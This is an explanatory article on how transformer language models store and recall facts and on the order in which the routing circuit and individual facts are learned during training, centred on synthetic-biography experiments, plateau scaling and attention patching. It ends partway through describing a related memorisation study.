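# How language models come to know facts: the order in which recall machinery and individual facts are learned

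## What a stored fact is and how a trained model recalls it

Factual recall is a language model's ability to complete a statement about the world from what it learned in training, without consulting a document. A language model is a neural network that learns facts about people and places while learning to continue an enormous amount of text. It stores these facts in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers want to know how a trained model recalls a fact partly because correcting a wrong one requires knowing where in the model to look.

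In this field, a fact links a subject and a relation to an answer. The subject is the person, place or thing the fact is about, the relation is the kind of information wanted, and the answer is that information. For example, (France, capital) leads to Paris. The experiments in *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) use invented people, such as James Frida Zhu, who was born in Shanghai. No other fact about Zhu implies the birthplace, so a model can continue "James Frida Zhu was born in" with "Shanghai" only if it has stored something about Zhu or guesses correctly.

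### From the prompt to a prediction

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each word counts as one token, the prompt "James Frida Zhu was born in" has six. In next-token prediction, the model uses these six tokens to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. During training, the correct answer is the token that actually follows in the text. The cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. If the correct token is "Shanghai", a probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39, and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11. Training repeatedly adjusts all the parameters to lower the average loss, in which a comma counts as much as a birthplace.

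The models discussed here are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Each token starts as a vector (a list of numbers), and every layer adds something to it. The running total at each position is the residual stream. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the step for position i at layer ℓ as

x(i, ℓ) = x(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ)

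where a is the contribution of attention and m the contribution of the feed-forward layer. Because layers add and do not overwrite, something that an early layer puts in place remains available later on unless a later addition cancels it.

Attention is the only part of the network that moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads that run in parallel. At a given position, a head computes a score for that position and for every earlier one, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, called the attention pattern. The head then multiplies the vector at each of those positions by a learned matrix, mixes the results in proportion to the weights, and adds the mix to the vector at the current position. For example, a head at "in" might put 0.7 of its weight on "Zhu" and spread the rest over the other words. Later positions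 get no weight, so "Zhu" can receive information from "James" and "Frida" but not from "born".

A feed-forward layer (many papers call it an MLP, for multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, give it, with constants left out, as

FF(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V

The layer compares the incoming vector x with each row of the matrix K. The function f, which typically sets negative numbers to zero, turns each comparison into a coefficient that determines how much of the corresponding row of V the layer adds to the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at "in" into probabilities for the next token.

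These rules mean that the model has to move information between positions. It must produce the answer at "in", but the name is split across three earlier positions that have no access to the words "was born in".

### The standard account of recall

Between 2020 and 2023, several groups pieced together how trained models solve this. Attention in the first layers copies the parts of the name to the last name token, so that the vector at "Zhu" stands for James Frida Zhu rather than anyone called Zhu. Feed-forward layers at that position then add information about the person, such as birthplace, university and employer. The relation comes later in the sentence and isn't available yet, so these layers add a good deal of information that the prompt doesn't need. Attention in later layers selects the information that fits the relation and moves it from "Zhu" to "in", where the model predicts "Shanghai".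 This step is called routing, and together with storage it makes up the recall circuit.

The idea that a feed-forward layer acts as a memory came first. In a 2020 study, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys (the rows of K) in a 16-layer model and had graduate students read the 25 training passages that activated each key most strongly. The students found at least one recognisable pattern for every key. In the lower layers it was often a shared last word, and in the higher layers it was more often a topic, such as television shows. In the upper layers, the corresponding row of V was also somewhat predictive of the next token. Its top-ranked token matched the actual next token of the key's strongest passage in up to 3.5% of cases, compared with 0.0004% expected by chance. The study examined patterns in text and did not test facts about named subjects.

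Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a method they called causal tracing to test which of a model's internal vectors matter for recalling a fact. They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its internal vectors. They then added random noise to the subject's name, which usually makes the model answer wrongly, and repeated the noisy run, each time restoring one vector from the clean run. Over 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector, at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Feed-forward contributions at that token recovered up to 6.6 points and attention contributions only 1.6, but attention mattered more at the end of the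 prompt.

Causal tracing shows more about where information is located than about how it moves through the model. To study that movement, Geva and colleagues (2023) blocked attention between positions in GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J, using about 1,200 prompts per model that the model answered correctly. When they stopped the final position from attending to the subject over a band of middle-to-upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt lowered it by 35 to 45%, and the drop occurred at earlier layers. This suggests that the relation reaches the final position before the information about the subject does.

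They also converted the vector at the last subject token into a ranking of vocabulary words to see what it contained. In the later layers, close to half of the top 50 words were ones that Wikipedia passages use in connection with the subject. Switching off ten consecutive early feed-forward layers cut that share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%. In the last step of recall, at least one attention layer sent the final position an update whose top-ranked word was the answer in 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts.

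*Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023) examines a narrower case in more detail. The team, at Google DeepMind, studied how the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model recalls which of three sports an athlete plays, using 1,500 athletes whom the model already classified correctly. Layers 0 and 1 combined the tokens of the name, feed-forward layers 2 to 6 looked up the sport, and a few attention heads, chiefly one in layer 16, moved it to the output. When the team replaced everything from layer 16 onward with a linear read-out built from that one head's weights, accuracy dropped only from 100% to 98%. When they also removed attention from layer 2 onward during the lookup, accuracy was still 94%, or 85% if the lookup stopped at layer 6. The athlete's name alone was nearly enough for the lookup to work, as one would expect if the lookup happens before the relation is known. The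 study covers only one relation with three possible answers, and the team did not claim to have explained other kinds of factual recall.

### A matrix that stores facts

How can a grid of numbers hold a list of birthplaces? Meng and colleagues treated the second matrix of a feed-forward layer as an associative memory, a device that Kohonen and Anderson described in 1972: given an input vector, it returns the output vector stored with it. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, use a simple construction. Fix one relation, say birthplace. Give every subject s a vector e(s) of length one and every answer a vector u(a), and add up one term per fact:

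W = Σ u(answer of s) · e(s)ᵀ

Each term is an outer product, a column of numbers times a row of numbers, which gives a matrix. Looking up a subject means multiplying W by the subject's vector and choosing the answer whose vector best matches the result. Every stored fact contributes to that result in proportion to the overlap (dot product) between its subject vector and the one being looked up. The overlap is exactly 1 when the two subjects are the same.

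For example, suppose Zhu has the vector (1, 0) and Ada Lovelace, who was born in London, has the vector (0, 1). Suppose also that the answer vectors are (1, 0) for Shanghai and (0, 1) for London. The sum W then has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and looking up Zhu returns a score of 1 for Shanghai and 0 for London. Neither fact affects the lookup of the other because the two subject vectors are at right angles.

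If we move Lovelace's vector to (0.6, 0.8), it overlaps with Zhu's. The second row of W becomes (0.6, 0.8), and looking up Zhu returns 1 for Shanghai and 0.6 for London. The answer is still right, but part of Lovelace's fact has leaked into it. This leakage is called interference, and it accumulates. If we add Alan Turing, who was also born in London, with the vector (0.8, −0.6), the second row becomes (1.4, 0.2).

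| Subject looked up | Score for Shanghai | Score for London | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | 1.0 | 1.4 | London (wrong) |
| Lovelace | 0.6 | 1.0 | London (right) |
| Turing | 0.8 | 1.0 | London (right) |

The matrix still stores Zhu's birthplace at full strength, but Zhu's vector partly overlaps with Lovelace's and Turing's, and together their associations raise London's score above Shanghai's. Changing the numbers in W wouldn't help. Zhu's vector equals 0.6 times Lovelace's plus 0.8 times Turing's, so any matrix that scores London above Shanghai for both of them must do the same for Zhu. One solution is to use vectors with more dimensions, which leave more room for subjects to lie nearly at right angles. Another is to put a non-linear step in front of the matrix, as a feed-forward layer does, so that a unit can respond to Zhu but not to the other two. Nichani and colleagues prove that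 the number of facts such memories can hold grows roughly in line with the number of parameters. Together, the stored associations form a per-fact table, which has to grow as facts are added.

Meng and colleagues based an editing method, ROME, on this picture. To make GPT-2 XL place the Space Needle in Paris, they add one more outer product to a single feed-forward matrix. A correction term accounts for overlaps between subject vectors, which protects the other memories. On a standard set of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time, compared with 22.2% before editing.

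### How later work has qualified the account

Changing a fact by editing one part of a model is weaker evidence that the fact is stored there than it first seemed. Geva and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Peter Hase and co-workers, who could change a fact by editing layers other than the ones where tracing methods locate it. Bau Lab's *Factual Association* summarises the objection that several layers and many parameters take part in recalling a fact, so a change to one place may leave the edit incomplete. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge? (2024)* reports such incomplete edits. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B, edits made with ROME carried over poorly to synonyms and to the same fact stated in reverse. If an edit had replaced what the model knows about a capital city, for example, it should have carried over to both.

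Attention heads can store facts as well as deliver them, so storage is not confined to feed-forward layers. In a 2023 study, Geva and colleagues examined cases where attention delivered the answer. The parameters of some attention head already contained the link from subject to answer in 30.2% of these cases in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J.

The last step also involves more than a single selection. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) found, mainly in Pythia 2.8B, that the output is a sum of separate contributions, none of which need be sufficient alone. For "The Colosseum is in the country of", some heads attend to the subject and promote things connected with the Colosseum, such as Italy and Rome. Others attend to the relation and promote countries in general, more or less regardless of the landmark. The model answers Italy because both groups of heads promote it. The heads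 that attend to the subject also promote irrelevant attributes. One of them promotes "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the prompt is about his country. In Zhu's case, promoting cities in general requires no knowledge of Zhu, and a model could learn to do it without storing any birthplaces.

Model families may differ too. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated causal tracing on several families and found the familiar feed-forward pattern in GPT and LLaMA models. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention had the larger effect. But in a second test, holding those attention layers in their corrupted state made hardly any difference. Choe and colleagues argued that this test did not suppress attention properly, and setting the layers' outputs to zero instead reproduced their first result.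 They may be right, but the finding then depends on which intervention one trusts.

It is also a little hard to reconcile with newer work on a larger Qwen model. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched Qwen2.5-7B for single feed-forward neurons that respond consistently to one subject across many prompts. For 99% of 200 well-known subjects, the best candidate was in the first six layers. Reversing and tripling the activation of the Barack Obama neuron cut the model's recall score for him from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump barely changed; 131 of the 200 neurons passed a test of this kind. They then replaced the name in a question with a placeholder and switched on the subject's neuron. The right answer appeared among the model's top five in 63.3% of cases, against 1.8% when they switched on a different subject's neuron. The 63.3%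 figure is somewhat generous, because they used only questions the model could already answer with the name present and tuned the activation strength for each subject. The effects were weaker in the six other models.

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) more basically challenges the idea that the feed-forward layer stores the facts. It shows, mostly with small models on synthetic data, that the subject's learned vector can contain all the answers, with the feed-forward layer only selecting the one that fits the relation. The model still has to bring subject and relation together at the position of the prediction. The claim that models need this routing has held up better than any particular claim about where facts are stored.

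### Knowing a fact and memorising a sentence

A model could also complete the prompt about Zhu by reproducing a string from its training text, if "James Frida Zhu was born in Shanghai" occurred there often enough. Zucchet and colleagues distinguish this memorisation, which is tied to particular training examples, from knowledge, which they define as information a model has stored about its training data independently of the wording. A model with knowledge of Zhu's birthplace can also complete "James Frida Zhu is a native of", even if its training text stated the fact only in other words. To measure knowledge, they test the model on each person with sentence forms it never saw for that person in training, so a correct answer has to come from something stored under the name.

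Nearly all the evidence for the recall circuit comes from models that had already finished training, so it does not show whether a model learns the routing and the stored facts together or one before the other. Each part seems to need the other. Attention from "in" to "Zhu" is of little use while the vector at "Zhu" contains nothing about the person, and a stored birthplace does not lower the loss until an attention head carries it to where the model makes its prediction. Zucchet and colleagues therefore followed models through training, and found that learning happened in three phases, with a long plateau in the middle.

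## Three phases in learning synthetic biographies

Zucchet and colleagues designed their training text so that a model's ordinary prediction error on certain tokens shows what it knows. This let them measure its knowledge at many points in one training run. Researchers usually measure knowledge by asking a model questions, but a model trained only on running text needs extra training, called fine-tuning, before it can answer them. Repeating that at every measurement would have taken too much computing power.

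### Biographies of invented people

The training text consists of short biographies. Each invented person has a unique full name and six facts: birth date, birthplace, university, major, employer and current location. To make a biography, a program picks a sentence template for each fact, such as "[name] is a native of [city]", fills it in and puts the six sentences in random order. The program writes a new biography each time the person comes up in training.

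Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, introduced the original version of this dataset, with 100,000 people. They trained models on the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, and then asked the same questions about the other half. When the training text contained one biography per person, with the facts always in the same order, the model answered 9.7% of these questions correctly. With five biographies per person, each worded differently and with the facts in a different order, it answered 96.6% correctly. When the wording varied but the order did not, it answered 41% correctly.

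If the employer always comes after the birth date and the university, the model can learn to predict it from those details instead of the name, since they identify the person about as well. Allen-Zhu and Li tested for this by training a simple classifier to read the employer from the model's internal vectors. With one biography per person in a fixed order, the classifier was right about 2% of the time until just before the employer appeared, hardly better than guessing. With five shuffled biographies per person, it was right almost every time, even before the text had given any of the six facts, because the model had linked the employer to the name.

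Zucchet and colleagues kept the shuffling but changed several other things so that every answer would test only recall. Every sentence now contains the full name, whereas the original dataset gives it once and then uses "he", "she" or "they". The name and the relation also both come before the answer. This rules out a sentence like "Shanghai is where James Frida Zhu was born", in which the model would have to predict the city before reading whom the sentence is about. They also inserted names and answers only after splitting the templates into tokens, because otherwise a year and the full stop after it could merge into a single token.

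Another change made the facts independent of each other. In Allen-Zhu and Li's data, the city where a person works depends on the employer, so anyone employed by Meta works in Menlo Park. Zucchet and colleagues replaced this city with a current location chosen at random. They also made a new biography for every exposure, as Allen-Zhu and Li had already done in a follow-up from the same series, *Physics of Language Models* (2024).

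The names come from lists of 900 first names, 900 middle names and 1,000 last names. In the default population of 64,000 people, about 64 share each last name, so "Zhu" alone is not enough to identify a person.

The team had a large language model write 25 template sentences per relation and checked them by hand. For each person, they used 20 in training and kept five for testing. The five differ from person to person, so training still covers every template.

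The default model is a transformer with 8 layers and 44 million parameters, not counting the vectors for individual tokens, which is tiny by current standards. It trains for 16,000 steps on 128 biographies each, using AdamW, a common form of gradient descent, to adjust its parameters. Each person is equally likely to be picked, so the model trains on about 32 biographies per person. Whole biographies almost never repeat, because each of the six relations has 20 templates and the sentences can appear in any order, which allows about 46 billion versions per person. Single sentences do repeat, each appearing between one and two times on average, so the test has to use wordings kept out of training.

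### The no-knowledge baseline

The main measure is attribute loss, which the researchers calculate by adding up the cross-entropy losses on each answer's tokens and then averaging over answers. The sum for each answer is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives the whole answer. For example, if the model gives "Erasmus" a probability of 0.005 and then gives the rest of the university's name a probability of 1, the loss is 5.3, the same as if the name were a single token with a probability of 0.005. The number of tokens in an answer therefore doesn't affect the comparison.

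To interpret the loss, we need to know how well a model could do without knowing anything about individuals. Such a model gives everyone the same probabilities. If a share p(a) of people have the answer a, and the model gives that answer the probability q(a), its average loss is

−Σ p(a) · ln q(a)

The loss is lowest when q equals p, where it equals the entropy of the answers. With n equally common answers, the entropy is ln n. For birthplace, the model does best by giving each of the 800 cities a probability of 1/800, for a loss of 6.68. If it instead gave Shanghai a probability of 0.5 and divided the rest equally among the other cities, its loss would be much lower for the few people born in Shanghai, but its average loss would rise to 7.37.

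The same calculation works for the other relations. For birth dates, the program picks the year (1900 to 2100), the month and the day (1 to 31) independently, so the entropy of the date is the sum of the three entropies, and impossible dates such as 31 February can occur.

| Relation | Possible answers | Lowest loss without knowledge of individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Birthplace | 800 | 6.68 |
| Current location | 800 | 6.68 |
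| University | 200 | 5.30 |
| Major | 100 | 4.61 |
| Employer | 500 | 6.21 |
| Birth date | 201 × 12 × 31 | 5.30 + 2.48 + 3.43 = 11.22 |
| Average | | 6.8 |

This average is the no-knowledge baseline. It is about 6.8 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms), which corresponds to choosing among roughly 880 equally likely answers.

If a model's attribute loss on the test sentences is below 6.8, it must have stored something about particular people. The test wordings rule out repeating a sentence from training, and the other facts in the biography give no hint of the answer. The remaining clue is the name, which helps only if the model has linked it to an answer.

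This reasoning depends on the facts being independent, which real facts often aren't. A person's name can suggest a country of birth, and an employer can suggest a city. A model trained on ordinary text could use such clues to beat the baseline for a person it has learned nothing about. Zucchet and colleagues remove these clues to get a clean measure, but their results apply directly only to facts that a model has to learn one by one.

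They also report attribute accuracy, the share of answers for which the model predicts every token correctly. Guessing would give about 0.3%. Accuracy complements loss because the same loss can arise in different ways. A loss of 3.4, half the baseline, could mean that the model predicts half of the answers perfectly and guesses the rest, or that it has narrowed every answer down to about 30 candidates. Accuracy would be about 50% in the first case and much lower in the second.

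### From common answers to individual facts

In the first phase, which is very short, the model learns how common each answer is for each relation. After "James Frida Zhu is a native of", it gives each of the 800 cities a probability of about 1/800, and it would do much the same for any other name. Attribute loss falls to the no-knowledge baseline.

The second phase is a plateau, in which training continues but attribute loss stays at the baseline and accuracy near zero. With 64,000 people, the plateau ends after about 3,400 steps, or a fifth of the training run, according to a curve that Zucchet and colleagues fitted to their results. By then the model has been trained on an average of about seven biographies of each person. These include several differently worded statements that Zhu comes from Shanghai, yet the model still gives Shanghai barely more probability than each of the other 799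 cities.

In the third phase, after the plateau ends, the model gradually learns which answers belong to which people. The loss drops below the baseline, and accuracy climbs over the rest of training.

The loss levels off during the plateau, as accuracy does. Accuracy alone would be weak evidence of a stall, because it counts partly correct answers as wrong and can stay at zero while a model steadily improves. The loss would fall in that case. It may not be perfectly flat, since a drop from 6.8 to 6.5 is hard to see on the published curves, which use a logarithmic scale covering several powers of ten. But the curves do show that any progress during the plateau is very small compared with what follows.

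These curves average five training runs with different random seeds. The runs differed so little that, for the rest of the study, the team ran each setting once and used the computing power this saved to try more settings.

### Plateau length and population size

When Zucchet and colleagues changed the number of people, from 4,000 to 256,000, the length of the plateau changed in a regular way. If N is the number of people, the step at which the plateau ends is close to

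0.43 · N^0.81

The curve fits closely (R² = 0.998, where 1 is a perfect fit). With an exponent of 0.81, doubling the number of people makes the plateau about 75% longer, rather than twice as long as it would be with an exponent of 1.

If we multiply the number of steps from the formula by 128 and divide by N, we get the number of biographies of each person the model has read when the plateau ends.

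| People | End of plateau (steps) | Biographies read per person |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 360 | 11 |
| 16,000 | 1,100 | 9 |
| 64,000 | 3,400 | 7 |
| 256,000 | 10,300 | 5 |

As the population grows by a factor of 64, the plateau becomes 29 times longer, while the number of biographies per person seen by the end of the plateau falls by about half. The number of biographies per person therefore predicts the end of the plateau better than the number of steps does. With 256,000 people, the plateau would take up almost two thirds of a 16,000-step run, leaving only about three more biographies per person for learning the facts.

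The formula describes how long the model takes to begin showing knowledge of individuals. It can recall hardly any facts by then, so having more facts to store does not readily explain why more people take longer to learn. Zucchet and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the delay. The parameters may be stuck near a saddle point, a flat region where training makes slow progress, or the model may need several biographies of the same person before the data show that the answers depend on who the person is. They think the nearly linear growth supports the second reason. It does so only partly, because if a fixed number of biographies per person were enough, the last column of the table would be constant, and it falls from 11 to 5. A larger population seems to help a little, perhaps because what the model learns from one person's biographies also brings it closer to learning about others.

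All of this assumes that everyone appears equally often. A larger population also means that each person appears less often, so these runs cannot separate the effect of population size from the effect of how often each person appears.

### Changing the text and the model

The wording and order of the sentences matter in these experiments too. Zucchet and colleagues gave each person 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 templates per relation, with the sentences shuffled, and compared these runs with one that had 16 templates but a fixed order. They found that some variety in wording was necessary and that shuffling was crucial, even with 16 templates. The need for shuffling fits Allen-Zhu and Li's explanation that a model can use earlier answers in place of the name.

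Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, measured how repeated, reworded biographies affect recall without fine-tuning the model on questions. They used their own biography dataset, with 120,000 people and five relations, and two small models of standard design. When each person had one biography, the smaller model, Pythia-160M, predicted the first token of the answer correctly 96% of the time in biographies it had trained on, but only 15% of the time in new biographies of the same people. With five biographies per person, accuracy on new biographies rose to 95%. The larger model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, showed nearly the same gap and improvement.

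Wang and colleagues also observed a long plateau, when the model's answers depended more on the template's wording than on the person's name. This is confirmation from a separate group, although they too followed Allen-Zhu and Li's design. *Facts in Stats* (2025) reports similar stages in a simpler task, where the model learns to link a source to a target. None of these datasets closely resembles ordinary text. In the biographies of Zucchet and colleagues, every sentence states one fact and gives the person's full name, whereas a news story may mention someone's employer in passing and never say where the person was born. Zucchet and colleagues didn't test other formats or vary the total number of templates.

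Changes to the training settings had less effect on the overall pattern. The same three phases appeared when Zucchet and colleagues varied the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.0016, weight decay (which pulls parameters towards zero) from 0.01 to 1, and the batch size from 32 to 512 biographies. With one run per setting, the results can't establish how much each setting changes the plateau's length, but they make one unlucky choice of settings an unlikely explanation for the plateau.

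The phases also appeared in models with 163 million and 400 million parameters. This is evidence that the plateau isn't caused by a lack of storage space, and a rough calculation supports the same conclusion. The six facts about one person amount to about 59 bits, so 64,000 people require about 3.8 million bits, and even the default model has more than ten times that many parameters.

In the last of these checks, they replaced attention with the recurrent layers of the Hawk model. A recurrent layer reads the text one token at a time and carries information forward in a fixed-size state, so it cannot access earlier tokens directly. The three phases still appeared, so a plateau can occur without attention. But a recurrent model faces a similar problem, because it has to learn to keep the name in its state until it has to predict the answer.

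## Replacing attention patterns to find what forms during the plateau

The attribute loss hardly changes during the plateau, so it doesn't show what, if anything, the model is learning. Zucchet and colleagues suspected that the model was building the attention routing needed for recall, and that it could learn facts only slowly until this routing was in place. If so, a model with good attention patterns from the first training step should learn facts without a plateau. They tested this with attention patching, which replaces a model's attention patterns with another model's during training.

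### How attention patching works

The experiment begins with an ordinary training run on the 64,000 invented people, which produces the reference model. The researchers used copies of this model (checkpoints) from steps 0, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000. The first four come from before the end of the plateau and the last three from after it.

They then trained a second model from the same initial weights as the reference model. Throughout training, this model used the attention patterns of one checkpoint in place of its own. Both models read the same biographies. At each layer, the checkpoint computed its attention patterns as usual and the second model used them. Each model then passed its own results to its own next layer.

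For example, if a head in the checkpoint puts 0.7 of its attention weight on "Zhu" when processing "in", the matching head in the second model has to do the same. But the second model uses its own vector at "Zhu", which at first contains nothing about Zhu's birthplace. It still has to learn the token vectors, what each head does with the information it reads, and everything in the feed-forward layers.

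Training uses backpropagation, which traces an error backwards through the network to compute the gradient, or how each parameter should change. The researchers blocked the gradient at the attention patterns, so the second model's errors could not change the checkpoint that supplied those patterns.

Attention patching measures how easily a model can learn when it has to use a given set of attention patterns, whereas causal tracing restores vectors in a model that is already trained.

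### The patterns improve while the loss stands still

The second model learned faster when its attention patterns came from later in the reference model's plateau. It had no plateau when the patterns came from after the reference model's plateau. The patterns improved mostly during the plateau, while the reference model's loss was almost flat.

The patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were an exception. They were significantly worse than those from step 0, before any training. Zucchet and colleagues think this is because the model first learns how common each answer is for each relation. To do that, it needs to read words such as "was born in" and can ignore the name. An untrained head spreads its attention about evenly, so "Zhu" gets a small share like every other token. After 500 steps, heads have shifted attention towards the words that give the relation, so a second model that has to use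 these patterns has less access to the name than it would with the untrained patterns.

Patterns from step 1,000 made learning slower, as one would expect if access to the name is what matters. If any trained model's patterns were better than an untrained model's simply because training makes them more orderly, the step 1,000 patterns should have helped.

The team also tried a version in which the model used its own attention up to a certain step and then kept the patterns of the checkpoint from that step. This in effect froze how the model computed attention while the rest continued to train. In a third version, they varied the step at which patching began and the age of the checkpoint independently. Switching to patched attention mid-run caused a temporary jump in the loss, which they reduced by resetting the optimizer (the procedure that turns gradients into parameter changes). They found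 that both versions supported the same conclusion. They ran each setting only once, so small differences between neighbouring checkpoints don't mean much.

### Where the model directs its attention

Attention patching does not show which part of the routing forms during the plateau. In the standard account, attention first gathers the name at its last token, then later moves information about the person to where the model predicts the answer. Zucchet and colleagues looked for signs of each step in the reference model, averaging over attention heads and 512 input sequences.

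For the first job, they measured how much attention the last name token pays to the rest of the name in the first layer, and found that it became high within a few hundred steps. By step 300, the model had trained on 38,400 biographies from a population of 64,000 people, so many of them hadn't appeared yet. The model can therefore gather names before it has learned anything about most of the people. The researchers suggest that gathering the name helps it predict which sentence template comes next, and that this part of the routing may not form so early on other kinds of text. In their data, at least, gathering the name doesn't explain the long plateau.

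For the second job, they measured attention from the position that predicts the first token of an answer. Later tokens would be a poor test, because a model given "Erasmus" can complete the university's name without having learned who attended it. At first, attention from this position to the person's name was low compared with attention to the other text, which includes the words that give the relation. It then rose throughout the plateau. This matches the patching results, including the poor performance of patterns from steps 500 and 1,000.

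The early layers also attended fairly heavily to the other text when predicting an answer. This is consistent with Geva and colleagues' (2023) finding that information about the relation reaches the final position before information about the subject does, but Zucchet and colleagues did not investigate it further. They also found that attention became more concentrated over the run, and that this concentration began to increase slightly more around the end of the plateau.

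The researchers acknowledge that these measurements have limits. An attention weight measures how much a head reads from a token, but not what it reads. A head can put 0.9 of its weight on "Zhu" and still contribute nothing if its learned matrix turns the vector there into zeros. The measurements are also correlational, and the researchers chose them to match a simplified account of recall, so the measurements could miss routing that works in some other way. Zucchet (2025) is accordingly cautious in *How does data shape learning?*, a talk on this work, saying that the circuit attention patching had detected "is likely the extraction circuit", which moves information from the name to the answer.

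### Why learning is slow without routing

Zucchet and colleagues explain why a model without this routing can't store Zhu's birthplace first and learn to retrieve it later. Their argument is about credit assignment, the problem of working out which parts of a network should change after an error.

Suppose the model wrongly predicts London after "James Frida Zhu was born in". To correct this, training needs to change what the model does at "Zhu", so that the vector there contains something about Shanghai. But the error arises at "in", and the main connection between the two positions is attention. Leaving out constants, the output of one head at position i is

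o(i) = Σ a(i, j) · M · x(j)

where the sum runs over position i and all earlier positions j, a(i, j) is the attention weight, x(j) is the vector at position j and M is the head's learned matrix. If g(i) is the gradient of the loss with respect to this output, the part of the gradient that reaches x(j) through M is

a(i, j) · Mᵀ · g(i)

So the same weight controls both how much information flows from "Zhu" to "in" and how much of the error signal flows back. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 100 tokens gives "Zhu" a weight of 0.01. If it gives "Zhu" 0.7 instead, the error signal there is 70 times as strong. With even attention, most of the signal goes to tokens such as "was" or a comma, where a change can't help the model distinguish Zhu from anyone else.

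The signal at the name is weak in this case but not zero, since several heads and layers contribute to it and the name appears in all six sentences of a biography. So the argument predicts slow learning rather than none. This fits the poor results with patterns from steps 500 and 1,000, when the name receives less attention than other text. The argument doesn't explain how the model eventually learns to attend to the name, which depends on the vector at "Zhu" becoming useful. Later sections cover the mathematical models of how the attention and the vector develop together.

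### Could the patterns contain facts about people?

The reference model and the second model learn facts about the same 64,000 people, so the reference model's attention patterns may help because they contain information about particular people, either in addition to general routing or instead of it.

Suppose, for example, that the reference model has already learned many birthplaces, and that one of its heads happens to put 0.7 of its weight on the last name and 0.2 on the middle name for people born in Shanghai, but 0.5 and 0.4 for people born in London. The second model could learn to infer the birthplace from these weights without storing anything about Zhu. The patterns could contain many such clues, since the default model has 64 heads and computes a pattern for each of them at every position. The reference model's upper layers also compute their patterns from vectors to which its lower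 layers may already have added facts. Testing the second model on new sentence forms doesn't remove the problem, because the checkpoint supplies the patterns for those sentences too.

The timing of the improvement makes this unlikely to be the whole explanation. At step 2,000, the reference model is still at the no-knowledge baseline, so its attention patterns can contain almost no facts, yet they work better than those from step 1,000. By step 4,000, the model has only begun to learn about individuals. Patterns from much later checkpoints could contain a lot of information about people, which makes the learning speed with those patterns harder to interpret.

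#### A reference model trained on groups of people in turn

In an appendix, Zucchet and colleagues report another patching experiment that is relevant to this problem, though they designed it for a different purpose. They split the 64,000 people into eight groups of 8,000 and trained a reference model on each group in turn for 2,000 steps, or 16,000 steps in total, without returning to earlier groups. They then patched attention patterns from this run's checkpoints into a second model, and compared its final attribute loss with the loss it reached when the reference model had trained on everyone at once.

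How far this answers the objection depends on which people the second model learned, which the researchers do not state outright. They describe the final loss as a measure of how good the patterns are for "the task at hand" and plot it alongside the result for a reference model trained on the whole population. This comparison makes most sense if the second model learned all 64,000 people in both cases.

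On that reading, the checkpoint from step 2,000 had been trained on only one eighth of the people the second model had to learn. If its patterns had helped only by passing on facts about those 8,000 people, the average loss could not have fallen below seven eighths of the baseline, or about 6.0. If they brought the final loss well below 6.0, they must have also helped with people the reference model had not seen in training. Zucchet and colleagues write that the patterns formed early in the reference model's run because it was training on fewer people at a time. Their formula for plateau length supports this, since it gives about 620 steps for a population of 8,000.

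The second model may instead have trained on the eight groups in turn, as the reference model did. Its final loss would then depend partly on how much it had forgotten about the earlier groups, so it would be a poor measure of the patterns. Either way, later checkpoints are less informative. By step 14,000, the reference model had trained on 56,000 of the people but had forgotten much of what it knew about the first groups.

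Attention in the same run fluctuated more than in the ordinary run, but it remained fairly stable when one group replaced another, especially towards the end. If the patterns had consisted largely of information about particular people, a new group should have disrupted them more. But stable averages can hide small differences between people, and the objection is about those differences.

#### A test with separate populations

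A direct test would use two populations, A and B, that have no one in common but draw names and answers from the same lists. The researchers would train one reference model on A and another on B, each until its plateau ended. They would then train new models on B, some with attention patterns from the first reference model and some with patterns from the second. Two comparison groups would also be trained on B, one with untrained patterns and one with no patching.

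If patterns from A removed the plateau as completely as patterns from B, the reference model must have learned routing that works for any person. Any advantage of the B patterns would show how much the effect depends on training the reference model and the new model on the same people. The new models should also start from different initial weights than the reference models. In the original experiment the two models started with identical weights, so the patterns may have worked better in the second model than they would in others.

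The closest existing experiment uses sequences of random bits instead of people. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) trained small transformers to memorise 100,000 sequences of 100 bits each, with some sequences appearing far more often than others. Because the bits were random, a model could predict them only by memorising them. Every 50 training steps, the researchers copied the model, froze the copy's attention weights and trained only its feed-forward layers on sequences it had never seen, stopping at 90% accuracy or after 1,000 steps, whichever came first.

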